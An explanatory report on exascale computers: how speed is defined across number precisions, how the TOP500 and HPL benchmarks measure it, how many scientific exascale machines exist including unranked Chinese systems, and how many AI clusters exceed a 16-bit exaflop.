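# Exascale computers: how many exist, and when they could become commonplace

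## What counts as an exascale computer, and what "commonplace" could mean

An exascale computer can do at least a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second. Governments built the first ones for scientific simulations of things like weather, new materials and nuclear weapons. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first on the public record in 2022, fourteen years after the first computer to reach a thousandth of that speed. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, and its November 2026 edition had five exascale machines at the top (TOP500, 2026).

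Companies that train AI models have assembled very large collections of chips, most of which never appear on that list and which mainly do lower-precision arithmetic. Whether these collections count as exascale, and when exascale power could become ordinary, depfends on the definition. For one rack of hardware now on sale, the most generous definition gives a speed 14,400 times higher than the strictest one.

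### Operations and speeds

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. "Floating-point" means that the computer stores each number as a string of digits plus an exponent, like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Many writers use "flops" for both, which causes confusion. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as a training run (the long calculation that produces an AI model), while FLOP/s measures a machine's speed.

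The prefixes go up in steps of a thousand: tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18), zetta (10^21). A one-exaflop machine running at full speed for a day, or 86,400 seconds, does 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP. A machine a tenth as fast does the same work in ten days.

"Exascale" usually also implies a single machine. Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on volunteers' home computers, passed a combined exaflop in 2020, but those computers could not work together on a single problem whose parts depend closely on one another. An AI cluster counts as a single machine if the links between its chips are fast enough for them to share one training run.

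### Why one chip has several speeds

A standard 64-bit number (FP64) uses 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits, which gives about 16 decimal digits of precision. The 16-bit formats give two or three decimal digits. A white paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA describes two 8-bit formats, one with 4 bits for the exponent and 3 for the digits, the other with 5 and 2. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and it is usable only because blocks of numbers share a scale factor.

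Computers calculate faster with short numbers for two reasons. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so a chip has room for many more small multipliers than large ones. Short numbers also take up less memory and less of the wiring that moves data. On Nvidia's H100, the chip that other AI hardware is usually compared with, going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed. Going from 64 bits to 16 makes the chip nearly 15 times faster, even though the numbers are only four times shorter, because Nvidia devotes much of the chip to "tensor cores", units that multiply whole blocks of short numbers at once.

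Science cannot simply switch to the short formats. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) notes that simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while machine learning gets good results at 32 bits and increasingly at fewer. A neural network tolerates much more rounding error than a climate model that feeds each step's result into the next.

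The number of H100s needed for an exaflop depends on the precision. NVIDIA lists the main version of the chip at 67 teraflops in FP64 and 1,979 teraflops in 16-bit, with an asterisk on the second figure. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the speed without it is half, or about 989 teraflops. This agrees with the white paper's pre-release estimate of 1,000 teraflops without sparsity and 2,000 with it.

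| Arithmetic | H100 peak speed (teraflops) | Chips for one exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general-purpose units | 34 | about 29,400 |
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 | about 14,900 |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | about 1,010 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | about 505 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | about 253 |

"Dense" means that the chip does every multiplication. "Sparse" means that the manufacturer also counts operations the chip skips. The chip can skip them when a developer has pruned a neural network so that two of every four neighbouring weights (the numbers a model learns) are zero. A model that hasn't been pruned this way gets no speedup. The cloud company Spheron warns its customers that Nvidia leads with the sparse numbers in its marketing.

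A 16-bit exaflop is 10^18 operations a second on 16-bit numbers at dense peak speed, which takes roughly 1,000 H100s. An FP64 exaflop takes about 15,000 H100s at peak speed, and more in practice.

### The exascale rack

Nvidia calls its GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 chips, "an exascale computer in a single rack". That claim is based on its speed in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, 1,440 petaflops. Without sparsity, its 4-bit speed is 720 petaflops, which is less than an exaflop. By Nvidia's figures, the two later racks, the GB300 and the Vera Rubin, are faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity but slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

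| Rack (72 chips) | 4-bit sparse | 4-bit dense | 16-bit dense | 64-bit | Racks for a 16-bit exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1,440 | 720 | 180 | 2.9 | 6 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,440 | 1,080 | 180 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3,600 | 2,520 | 288 | 2.4 | 4 |

(Speeds in petaflops. For the GB200 and GB300, the 16-bit figures are half of Nvidia's sparse ones.)

Reaching an FP64 exaflop at peak would take 10,000 GB300 racks, compared with about 350 of the older GB200 racks. Progress in AI chips therefore does not automatically carry over to scientific computing, and a trend in one number format can't be used to predict when computers will reach a milestone in another. Low-precision figures also inflate the apparent performance of whole sites. Nvidia advertises a 100-megawatt site of 40,000 Rubin chips as 2 zettaflops, which is a sparse 4-bit figure. In dense 16-bit arithmetic,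 the site has 160 exaflops, less than a twelfth as much.

In 2022, before these racks existed, the H100 white paper described a group of 256 chips as an exaflop, measured in sparse 8-bit arithmetic.

### Measured speed and peak speed

Supercomputing has a stricter tradition. The TOP500 list ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a huge system of linear equations, *n* equations in *n* unknowns. The method is LU factorisation, which is the elimination that students learn at school in a form that suits computers. It takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, so

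speed = (2/3)*n*³ ÷ time taken.

Solving a system of 25 million equations takes about 10^22 operations, which a machine sustaining exactly one exaflop finishes in just under three hours. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires 64-bit arithmetic throughout. It excludes methods that find an approximate answer in lower-precision arithmetic and then refine it, as well as multiplication algorithms that need fewer operations than the formula assumes.

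A machine's Rmax is the highest speed it reaches on this test. Its Rpeak is a theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the operations each processor can do per clock tick by the number of ticks per second and the number of processors. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* defines it as the "speed that the vendor is guaranteed never to exceed".

In the June 2026 figures from TOP500 (2026), the five exascale machines' measured speeds ranged from 51% to 82% of their peaks. America's El Capitan has a slightly higher Rpeak than China's LineShine (2.82 exaflops against 2.74), but LineShine leads the list because it scored 2.20 exaflops on the test, against El Capitan's 1.81. H100 machines on the June 2024 list reached roughly 36 to 43 teraflops per chip, so a measured FP64 exaflop would take about 23,000 to 28,000 H100s rather than the 15,000 the data sheet implies.

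Even Rmax overstates a machine's speed on many other tasks, because solving dense equations is unusually regular work that keeps the processors busy. On HPCG, a companion test that spends most of its time fetching data from memory, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, about 1% of its HPL speed. Rmax is still the best basis for counting scientific machines, because it is measured under common rules and has a long record.

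HPL-MxP is a newer test for machines with fast low-precision arithmetic, and it allows a shortcut that HPL rules out. The computer first factors the matrix, which is nearly all of the work, in low precision, normally 16-bit. It then corrects the rough answer in 64-bit arithmetic until it is as accurate as HPL's. This usually takes a handful of rounds, and a run that needs more than 50 is invalid. The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time. Many of those operations were not 64-bit, so the scores "are not the traditional flop/s", as Dongarra and Luszczek point out.

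El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops on the mixed-precision test, nine times its HPL result, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report on the November list. LineShine, which has no accelerator chips, scores only 3.6 times its HPL result. Japan's Fugaku passed one exaflop on the mixed-precision test in 2020 but scored just over 0.4 on HPL, so some histories call it the first exascale computer and others name Frontier.

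A technical note, *HPL MxP*, makes the fair criticism that on a very large problem the low-precision phase takes almost all the time, so the score mostly reflects tensor-core speed. Entries using 8-bit arithmetic began to appear around November 2025 and could roughly double a machine's score on the same problem. The organisers then set a minimum of 16 bits. HPL-MxP shows what a machine can do with low-precision arithmetic, so adding its exaflops to HPL's would be a mistake.

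### H100-equivalents and utilisation

Operators rarely run either test on AI clusters. Analysts instead multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, and often express the total in H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI takes a cluster's highest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic and divides it by an H100's 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) specifies non-sparse figures. For clusters built after 2024, it sets the minimum size for inclusion at 1,000 H100s, which is almost exactly one 16-bit exaflop.

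Epoch cautions that the H100-equivalent "isn't a well defined measurement", and it can understate or overstate 16-bit speed. It understates Frontier's, because Frontier's chips are no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit. Frontier's 14.4 exaflops of 16-bit speed count as 7,283 H100-equivalents, though matching it in 16-bit arithmetic would take about twice that many real H100s. The unit overstates the 16-bit speed of a Rubin chip, which counts as nearly nine H100s in 8-bit but only four in 16-bit, because Nvidia has improved its 8-bit speed more. A thousand H100-equivalents could therefore be anything from about 0.45 to 2 exaflops of 16-bit computing, depending on the chips. The conversion is sound for a cluster of H100s, but is good only to within a factor of about two for a mixed stock of old and new chips.

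Peak speed is also a poor measure of how much work a computer gets done. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. For AI training, 40% is a reasonable assumption, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At that rate, a machine with a peak of one exaflop at 16-bit precision does about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day, and sustaining an exaflop in training takes about 2,500 H100s.

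An exaflop on the TOP500 list is a measured speed in FP64 arithmetic. The AI standard is looser because it counts 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, and accepts the speed on a data sheet without a test.

### Four meanings of "commonplace"

A type of computer can be common in national laboratories but absent from homes. This section separates four meanings of "commonplace" because they are measured in different units and depend on different trends.

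*Every machine on the TOP500 list is exascale.* This is the scientific version of "commonplace", measured in FP64 by Rmax. The slowest machine on the November 2026 list ran at 2.857 petaflops, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), so the bottom of the list has to rise 350-fold. The test is clear and easy to check, but it covers only 500 elite machines and depends on owners continuing to submit results. Only 27 systems on that list were new, the fewest ever.

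*An organisation can buy a 16-bit exaflop for $1 million.* A university department or a medium-sized company can spend that much on equipment. The price has to cover a working cluster, not just the chips, but excludes buildings and electricity. Epoch's cost formula multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 for the servers around them and by 1.23 for linking the servers together, so the finished cluster costs about twice as much as its chips before any bulk discount. To meet the $1 million threshold, chips would therefore have to cost roughly $500 per H100 equivalent.

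*Anyone can rent one.* Under this definition, a customer with a bank card can hire a 16-bit exaflop by the hour, without a long contract or a negotiation. This is the easiest of the four to satisfy, since the customer never pays for the whole machine. The renter is buying FLOP, and one hour at 40% utilisation provides 1.4 × 10^21. The bill is about the same whether that work takes an hour on one exaflop or ten hours on a tenth of one. However, the provider must have a thousand or so linked chips free at the same moment.

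*A household can own one for $10,000 and run it from an ordinary socket.* This is closest to what people mean by a commonplace computer, and it is by far the hardest definition to meet. The price is a hundredth of the organisation's, or about $10 for each H100's worth of computing with everything included. An ordinary socket supplies about 1.5 to 3 kilowatts continuously, depending on the country. A thousand H100s draw up to 700 watts each, which comes to about 1.3 megawatts with Epoch's allowance of 82% more for the rest of the servers and network. Energy efficiency would have to improve by a factor of roughly 430 to 860 over the H100's, however cheap the chips become.

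## Counting the scientific exascale machines

Five computers meet the strictest definition of exascale, a measured exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (蔺, 2026) lists the top five for November 2026 in the same order as in June. Their scores did not change either, so TOP500's June specifications still apply.

| Machine and site | Main chips | Rmax | Rpeak | Power (MW) | First exascale result | Announced cost |
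|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, Shenzhen, China | LX2 processors | 2.198 | 2.736 | 42.2 | June 2026 | unknown |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore, California | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 2.821 | 29.7 | November 2024 | $600 million |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 2.056 | 24.6 | May 2022 | $600 million |
| Aurora, Argonne, Illinois | Intel GPU Max | 1.012 | 1.980 | 38.7 | May 2024 | $500 million |
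| JUPITER Booster, Jülich, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 | 1.226 | 15.8 | November 2025 | €500 million |

(Speeds in FP64 exaflops.)

The costs are not quite comparable, because JUPITER's includes several years of operation. Of the American machines, El Capitan cost about $330 million per measured exaflop and Aurora about $490 million.

JUPITER scored exactly 1.000 exaflops, and Aurora exceeded one exaflop by about 1%. The sixth machine, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni, reached only 0.57 exaflops. The five exascale machines account for 7.4 of the 19.6 exaflops on the whole list.

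### How LineShine reached first place without accelerators

The other four machines do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which act as accelerators for ordinary processors (CPUs). LineShine has only CPUs, 45,360 of them, but it is still fast because each one contains the kind of circuits that make GPUs fast.

The processor, called the LX2, has 304 cores running at 1.55 billion clock ticks a second. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a paper by scientists who used an early version of the machine, mentions built-in 8-by-8 matrix operations. Such a unit takes eight numbers from one matrix and eight from another, forms all 64 products and adds each product to a running total. That makes 128 operations per tick, and the multiplication reproduces the published peaks:

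128 × 1.55 billion × 304 cores = 60.3 teraflops per processor

60.3 teraflops × 45,360 processors = 2.74 exaflops

*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the LX2's power draw as 690 watts, so the chip roughly matches an Nvidia H100 in both power draw and speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The LX2 does the work of an accelerator, although the system's parts list includes none.

A fast matrix unit sits idle if data arrives too slowly. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of very fast memory in the same package and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside it, with dedicated hardware to move data between the two. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) calls the design "Online Acceleration". The university, where LineShine's chief designer Lu Yutong is a professor, says this design avoids the overhead of copying data between CPU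 and GPU.

Dongarra also reports that LineShine's test problem had 37.6 million equations. By the HPL formula, solving them takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at the measured speed. The table of coefficients alone fills 11.3 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory.

LineShine's design makes it less efficient than El Capitan, using 42% more power for about 21% more speed. It is also much less impressive for training AI, because its processors are only four times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit, while the H100 is nearly 15 times faster.

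Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, writes that the Shenzhen centre designed the chip with Huawei. Nobody has officially named the chip's manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026) names the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as the obvious candidate, but only by elimination.

### The machines China has not submitted

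China stopped submitting its fastest computers to the TOP500 list around 2021, after the United States put a Sunway supercomputing centre and the manufacturer Sugon on its "entity list", which restricts what American firms may sell them. According to Tom's Hardware, Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit. He attributes this to a wish to avoid American attention rather than a lack of fast machines.

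The evidence is best for OceanLight, a Sunway machine that also uses only CPUs. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) describes simulating a quantum computer on 107,520 of the machine's processors. The flame paper gives each processor a peak of 13.8 teraflops in FP64, for a total of 1.49 exaflops. The trade publication The Next Platform reported a similar figure, 1.5 exaflops, in 2024.

OceanLight's HPL score is less certain. The Next Platform, citing rumour, put it at about 1.22 exaflops, while press reports in 2021 had said 1.05. The machine needs to reach 67% of its peak to pass one exaflop. Its predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, reached 74%, and the same efficiency would give OceanLight 1.10 exaflops. The flame paper counts slightly fewer processors, 102,400, but even with that count the same efficiency would give 1.05 exaflops.

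Tianhe-3, from China's National University of Defense Technology, is a harder case. The Next Platform reported rumours of a 2.05-exaflop peak and 1.57 exaflops on HPL. It then chose a number of the university's MT-3000 chips, 160,000, that would produce those speeds, so its calculation is not evidence that the rumours are true.

*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), which describes a simulation of reactor steel on Tianhe-3, gives the machine a lower peak of 1.6 exaflops, from more than 110,000 nodes (a node is one of the small computers that make up a large one). At the 11.6 teraflops per chip that the chip's designers published, 110,000 chips would provide only about 1.28 exaflops. The designers expected a 100-cabinet system to reach about 75% of its peak on HPL. At that efficiency, Tianhe-3 would reach 1.2 exaflops on HPL if its peak is 1.6, or 0.96 if its peak is 1.28.

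It is also unclear whether Tianhe-3 is the same machine as Xingyi, which China unveiled in Guangzhou in December 2023. The Next Platform assumed that it was, but readers commenting on the article objected that Tianhe-3 is a different computer, further north. Press reports at the time of the unveiling said that Xingyi doubled the speed of the older Tianhe-2A, which would mean only about 0.2 exaflops. Counting Tianhe-3 and Xingyi as two exascale machines would therefore be a mistake, whether or not they are the same computer.

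There are also reports of a third unranked machine, and the best candidate is a system called CNIS. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, mentions CNIS and OceanLight as exascale systems that China might submit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained a chemistry model on CNIS and LineShine. CNIS has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, and each accelerator has a peak of 32.7 teraflops in FP64, so the system's peak is 1.47 exaflops. Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured 1.0 exaflops on CNIS, but they used 32-bit arithmetic, so the result can't be used as an HPL score.

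CNIS would need 68% efficiency to pass the test. Of the four ranked exascale machines with GPUs, only JUPITER exceeds that, at 82%. The other three reach between 51% and 66%, so a machine with a peak well above one exaflop can easily fail.

| Unranked machine | Peak (FP64 exaflops) | Rumoured HPL score | Efficiency needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.22 | 67% to 71% |
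| Tianhe-3 | 1.3 to 2.05 | 1.57 | 49% to 78% |
| CNIS | 1.47 | none | 68% |

### What LineShine's appearance changes

LineShine makes the older reports easier to believe, since it shows that a Chinese centre can build a machine of this size from domestic chips and run it at 80% of its peak. It doesn't confirm them, because Dongarra says its hardware development began in 2023, and its processor is largely unrelated to the ones in OceanLight or Tianhe-3.

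Scientists had described LineShine in papers before it appeared on the list. The flame paper used a 256-node pilot system in August 2025, and Zhou and colleagues reported in April 2026 that they had run their model on 12.4 million of LineShine's cores. A large machine for open science has many users who want to publish, so a computer reserved for weapons work could stay hidden for longer. Morgan strongly suspects that China has "several more exascale machines" but names only OceanLight and Tianhe-3.

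China's reasons for submitting LineShine can only be inferred. Tom's Hardware cites reports that its developers used no public money, which would lower the political risk, and notes that the machine has no Western parts whose supply Washington could cut off. The change of policy may be narrow. No other Chinese exascale machine joined the list in November, although a new China Telecom cloud system with Chinese accelerators did, according to ServerNews's *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian news report.

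### Five to eight

The world probably has between five and eight scientific exascale machines. The lower figure includes only computers with a published HPL score. The upper figure is right only if all three unranked Chinese machines could pass the test.

Seven is a reasonable single estimate. OceanLight very likely belongs in the count, because two independent papers support its peak performance and it would need only typical efficiency for a machine of its type to qualify. Tianhe-3 and CNIS could each reach or miss the exascale threshold, and it would not be surprising if only one reached it.

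This range leaves out commercial AI clusters, some of which could probably pass an exaflop on HPL if their owners ran it. It also counts only machines that reach an exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic. The reactor-steel paper lists a Chinese cluster from the company Tecorigin with only 512 nodes and a peak of 1.31 exaflops, but that peak is in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Folding@home and the meaning of "one machine"

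Folding@home, the volunteer protein-simulation project, reached an exaflop two years before Frontier. In early 2020 hundreds of thousands of people joined to help research the coronavirus. The project announced a combined speed of about 1.5 exaflops in March and 2.4 in April. Its scientists later published a more cautious estimate of 1.01 exaflops at the peak, from about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores.

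The work suited home computers because the project could split it into independent pieces. Each volunteer's computer downloaded a protein in some starting position, simulated a short stretch of its motion and sent back the result. The scientists combined many of these simulations to describe the protein's behaviour statistically. If one computer dropped out, the project sent its piece to another.

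HPL is very different because each step of the elimination affects the rest of the matrix. When *P* computers share a system of *n* equations in the usual arrangement, each has to receive roughly *n*²/√*P* numbers. If 280,000 homes shared LineShine's test problem, each would have to receive about 21 terabytes, which would take around 200 days at 10 megabits a second. LineShine completed the entire calculation in four and a half hours.

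By the definition used here, Folding@home supplied an exaflop of computing but was not an exascale computer, because of how its machines were linked. Most of its arithmetic was also 32-bit, and nobody measured it with HPL. For a problem that splits into independent pieces, the volunteers' computers were still as useful as a supercomputer. Their combined speed fell well below an exaflop again as people left.

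### Machines on order

Governments have ordered more exascale machines. The dates below are the ones that the buyers and manufacturers announced in 2025.

| Machine | Site | Announced schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Recoque | Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | deliveries from 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |
| FugakuNEXT | Kobe, Japan | operation around 2030 |
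| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | no firm date |

Alice Recoque, which uses AMD chips, is to be Europe's second exascale machine. It had no exascale score on the November 2026 list, so the June 2027 list is the earliest that could include one. Discovery will succeed Frontier. It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the US Department of Energy, and the smaller one, Lux, entered the November list at No. 14, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). Before LineShine took first place, Cozma had expected the next machine to do so to be either Discovery or FugakuNEXT.

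Whether Solstice will count depends on which chips it uses as well as how many. The plan is for 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a family that includes both the GB200 and the GB300. With GB200s, Solstice would have a peak 64-bit speed of about 4 exaflops. With GB300s, it would have about 0.14, far below the scientific threshold, even though it would be one of the largest AI machines in any public laboratory.

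Exascale machines have usually arrived later than announced. Frontier was due in 2021 and passed an exaflop in May 2022. El Capitan was due in 2023 but took until November 2024, and JUPITER slipped from 2024 to November 2025. Aurora had the longest delay. In 2019 the Department of Energy and Intel promised an exaflop in 2021, but the machine didn't reach it until May 2024. A delay of one to three years would mean that Discovery gets its first users between 2030 and 2032 and FugakuNEXT arrives in the early 2030s.

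New machines also replace old ones. Oak Ridge is unlikely to run Frontier for long after Discovery takes over, because Frontier uses almost 25 megawatts. If Alice Recoque, Discovery and FugakuNEXT all arrive and only Frontier retires, the TOP500 will list seven exascale machines in the early 2030s, plus Solstice if it qualifies and any others China submits.

### Why so few new machines joined the list

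Of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list, 27 were new, a record low. The top ten did not change. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's Hangang, entered at No. 12 with 0.34 exaflops. Together, the 500 machines were 4.4% faster than in June. At that pace, their combined speed would take about eight years to double.

The organisers attribute this to new hardware going into large AI clusters. 翁, citing the American trade publication Network World, reports that they think growth has shifted to "AI factories" and from capability systems to capacity systems. Capability systems are built to solve single problems too large for smaller computers, while capacity systems run many separate jobs.

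Supercomputing no longer doubles its performance every two years, which Morgan calls "a budgetary thing much more than it is a technology thing". The two explanations are compatible, since laboratories with fixed budgets have to buy chips in the same market as AI companies.

A low number of newcomers can also mean that owners aren't submitting their machines. An AI company gains little from taking a cluster out of service for hours to solve linear equations. Some companies do take part. Eni has two machines in the top ten, and Microsoft's Eagle, built from H100s, is seventh with 0.56 exaflops. But Cozma asks why the list omits the largest AI systems, such as xAI's Colossus 2, which has more than 550,000 Blackwell chips. Readers can't tell from the turnover figure alone whether laboratories couldn't afford new computers or companies bought them and never ran the test.

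## Counting the AI clusters that exceed an exaflop

Many computers can exceed an exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, and some could years ago. Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had a 16-bit peak of 3.5 exaflops in 2019, and about a thousand H100s are now enough to reach one exaflop. Hundreds of AI clusters are at least that large, and the total may be a couple of thousand. Nobody has a complete list, so any count has to combine partial databases with estimates of how many chips manufacturers have sold.

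### Epoch's list of clusters

The main public list is Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, with 482 records. To build it, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*) searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, then checked the resulting list of about 2,500 possible systems by hand. They also added machines from the TOP500, reports on how companies had trained particular models, and GPU rental sites.

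Each entry is a set of AI chips on one campus. Its speed is the owner's figure or, failing that, the data-sheet peak.

The 482 records represent fewer than 482 exascale machines. The minimum of 1,000 H100s applies only to systems built after 2024. For earlier systems, Epoch AI included any cluster at least 1% as fast as the largest one at the time, and when Summit was the largest, 1% was only about 0.035 exaflops. Epoch AI also creates a new record when an owner substantially upgrades a cluster, so the Colossus cluster in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, appears three times, at 100,000, 200,000 and 276,000 H100-equivalents.

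The database contains at least 23 exascale clusters. *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces the 25 largest records, lists the smallest of them at 8,000 H100-equivalents, which is far above an exaflop. Two of the 25 are older versions of Colossus, leaving 23 separate machines.

Pilz and colleagues estimated that the American systems totaled 850,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, about three-quarters of the database's total, which was therefore around 1.1 million. The 23 largest machines account for about 0.8 million of that. The remaining 0.3 million is enough for at most 300 more clusters of 1,000, or 100 averaging 3,000. The database therefore contains between 23 and about 320 exascale clusters, and probably a little over 100.

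### What the missing clusters do to the count

Epoch estimates that the database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues got this range by comparing their totals with estimates of chip production and of what individual companies own. Coverage varies widely by chip and by company. The database includes between 20% and 37% of all H100s but under 4% of Google's TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself. It includes 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's.

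If the database holds 120 exascale clusters and covers 10% to 20% of the total, the world had 600 to 1,200 of them in early 2025. This assumes that the missing clusters are about as large as the listed ones. Companies tend to publicise their biggest machines, so the missing clusters may be smaller and more numerous. But Google builds very large sites, and the database omits most of its chips.

Evidence from China also suggests a number in the hundreds. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, cites a government-affiliated Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. Some of these were only planned, but Pilz and colleagues quote a market-research estimate that China had 725 exaflops of 16-bit capacity at the end of that year. That would average about three exaflops per centre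 across 250 centres.

### How fast the largest clusters grew

Pilz and colleagues also used the database to measure growth. They began with 389 systems that started operating between January 2019 and March 2025, and selected the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they came online. They then fitted a constant growth rate to each quantity.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
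|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak speed | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| Power | 2.0 times | 12 months |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 times | 28 months |

The first figure is roughly the product of the next two, so half of the growth came from using more chips. The record doubled every nine months largely because the leading buyers nearly doubled their spending every year. Their higher spending doesn't make an exaflop cheaper for anyone else, which matters for any forecast of when an exaflop becomes ordinary. The researchers estimated most of the costs from list prices, and they expect the true cost of a given cluster to be within a factor of three of their estimate.

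Companies replaced governments as the main owners, with their share of the capacity in the database rising from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The speed of the leading company machines multiplied by 2.7 each year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones. By March 2025 the largest public system, El Capitan, had 22% of the 16-bit speed of the company-owned Colossus, which had cost an estimated $7 billion. Gaps in the database probably don't explain this shift. Companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so their true share is likely to be even higher.

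### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch no longer maintains the cluster list and directs readers to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which covered 99 large sites in late November 2026. Its analysts use building permits and satellite pictures, in which they count the cooling units around each building. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the equipment can draw. When the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI estimates it from the power. For Nvidia's GB200 racks the formula is roughly

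chips = power for computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

where 1.74 allows for the rest of the servers and the network.

The largest site is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It has 1,246 megawatts for computing equipment. With chips rated at 1,200 watts, as in the GB200 rack, the formula gives 597,000 chips. Each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so the total is 1.49 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's own figure of 1,475,000. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

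| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | 16-bit exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | about 1,500 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | about 1,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | about 800 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | about 800 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | about 800 |

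Growth has been faster than the earlier trend. Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest cluster would reach 500 exaflops in June 2026 and 1,000 in June 2027. Colossus 2 passed 1,000 exaflops at least half a year early. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100 exaflops.

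A site in this database may contain more than one machine, because Epoch groups buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. Colossus 2 could be one cluster or several, but each would be far above the threshold.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Chip sales show how much capacity exists outside the known sites. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That total counts all the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, including some that owners haven't installed yet and those they have retired.

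The total must now be much higher, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it was about 35 million H100-equivalents in early December 2026.

The data-centre figures give a similar estimate. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, all 99 sites, which total 15.7 gigawatts, would hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, which implies a world total of about 37 million. The two estimates overlap in their sources, because Epoch calculates the coverage from its own sales figures. Both fall between 30 and 40 million, or 30,000 to 40,000 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic.

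A stock of 35 million H100-equivalents that grows 2.5-fold a year gains about seven million each quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* attributes two million of the gain in the third quarter of 2026 to shipments of Google's TPUs, which is about 22 exaflops of new capacity a day.

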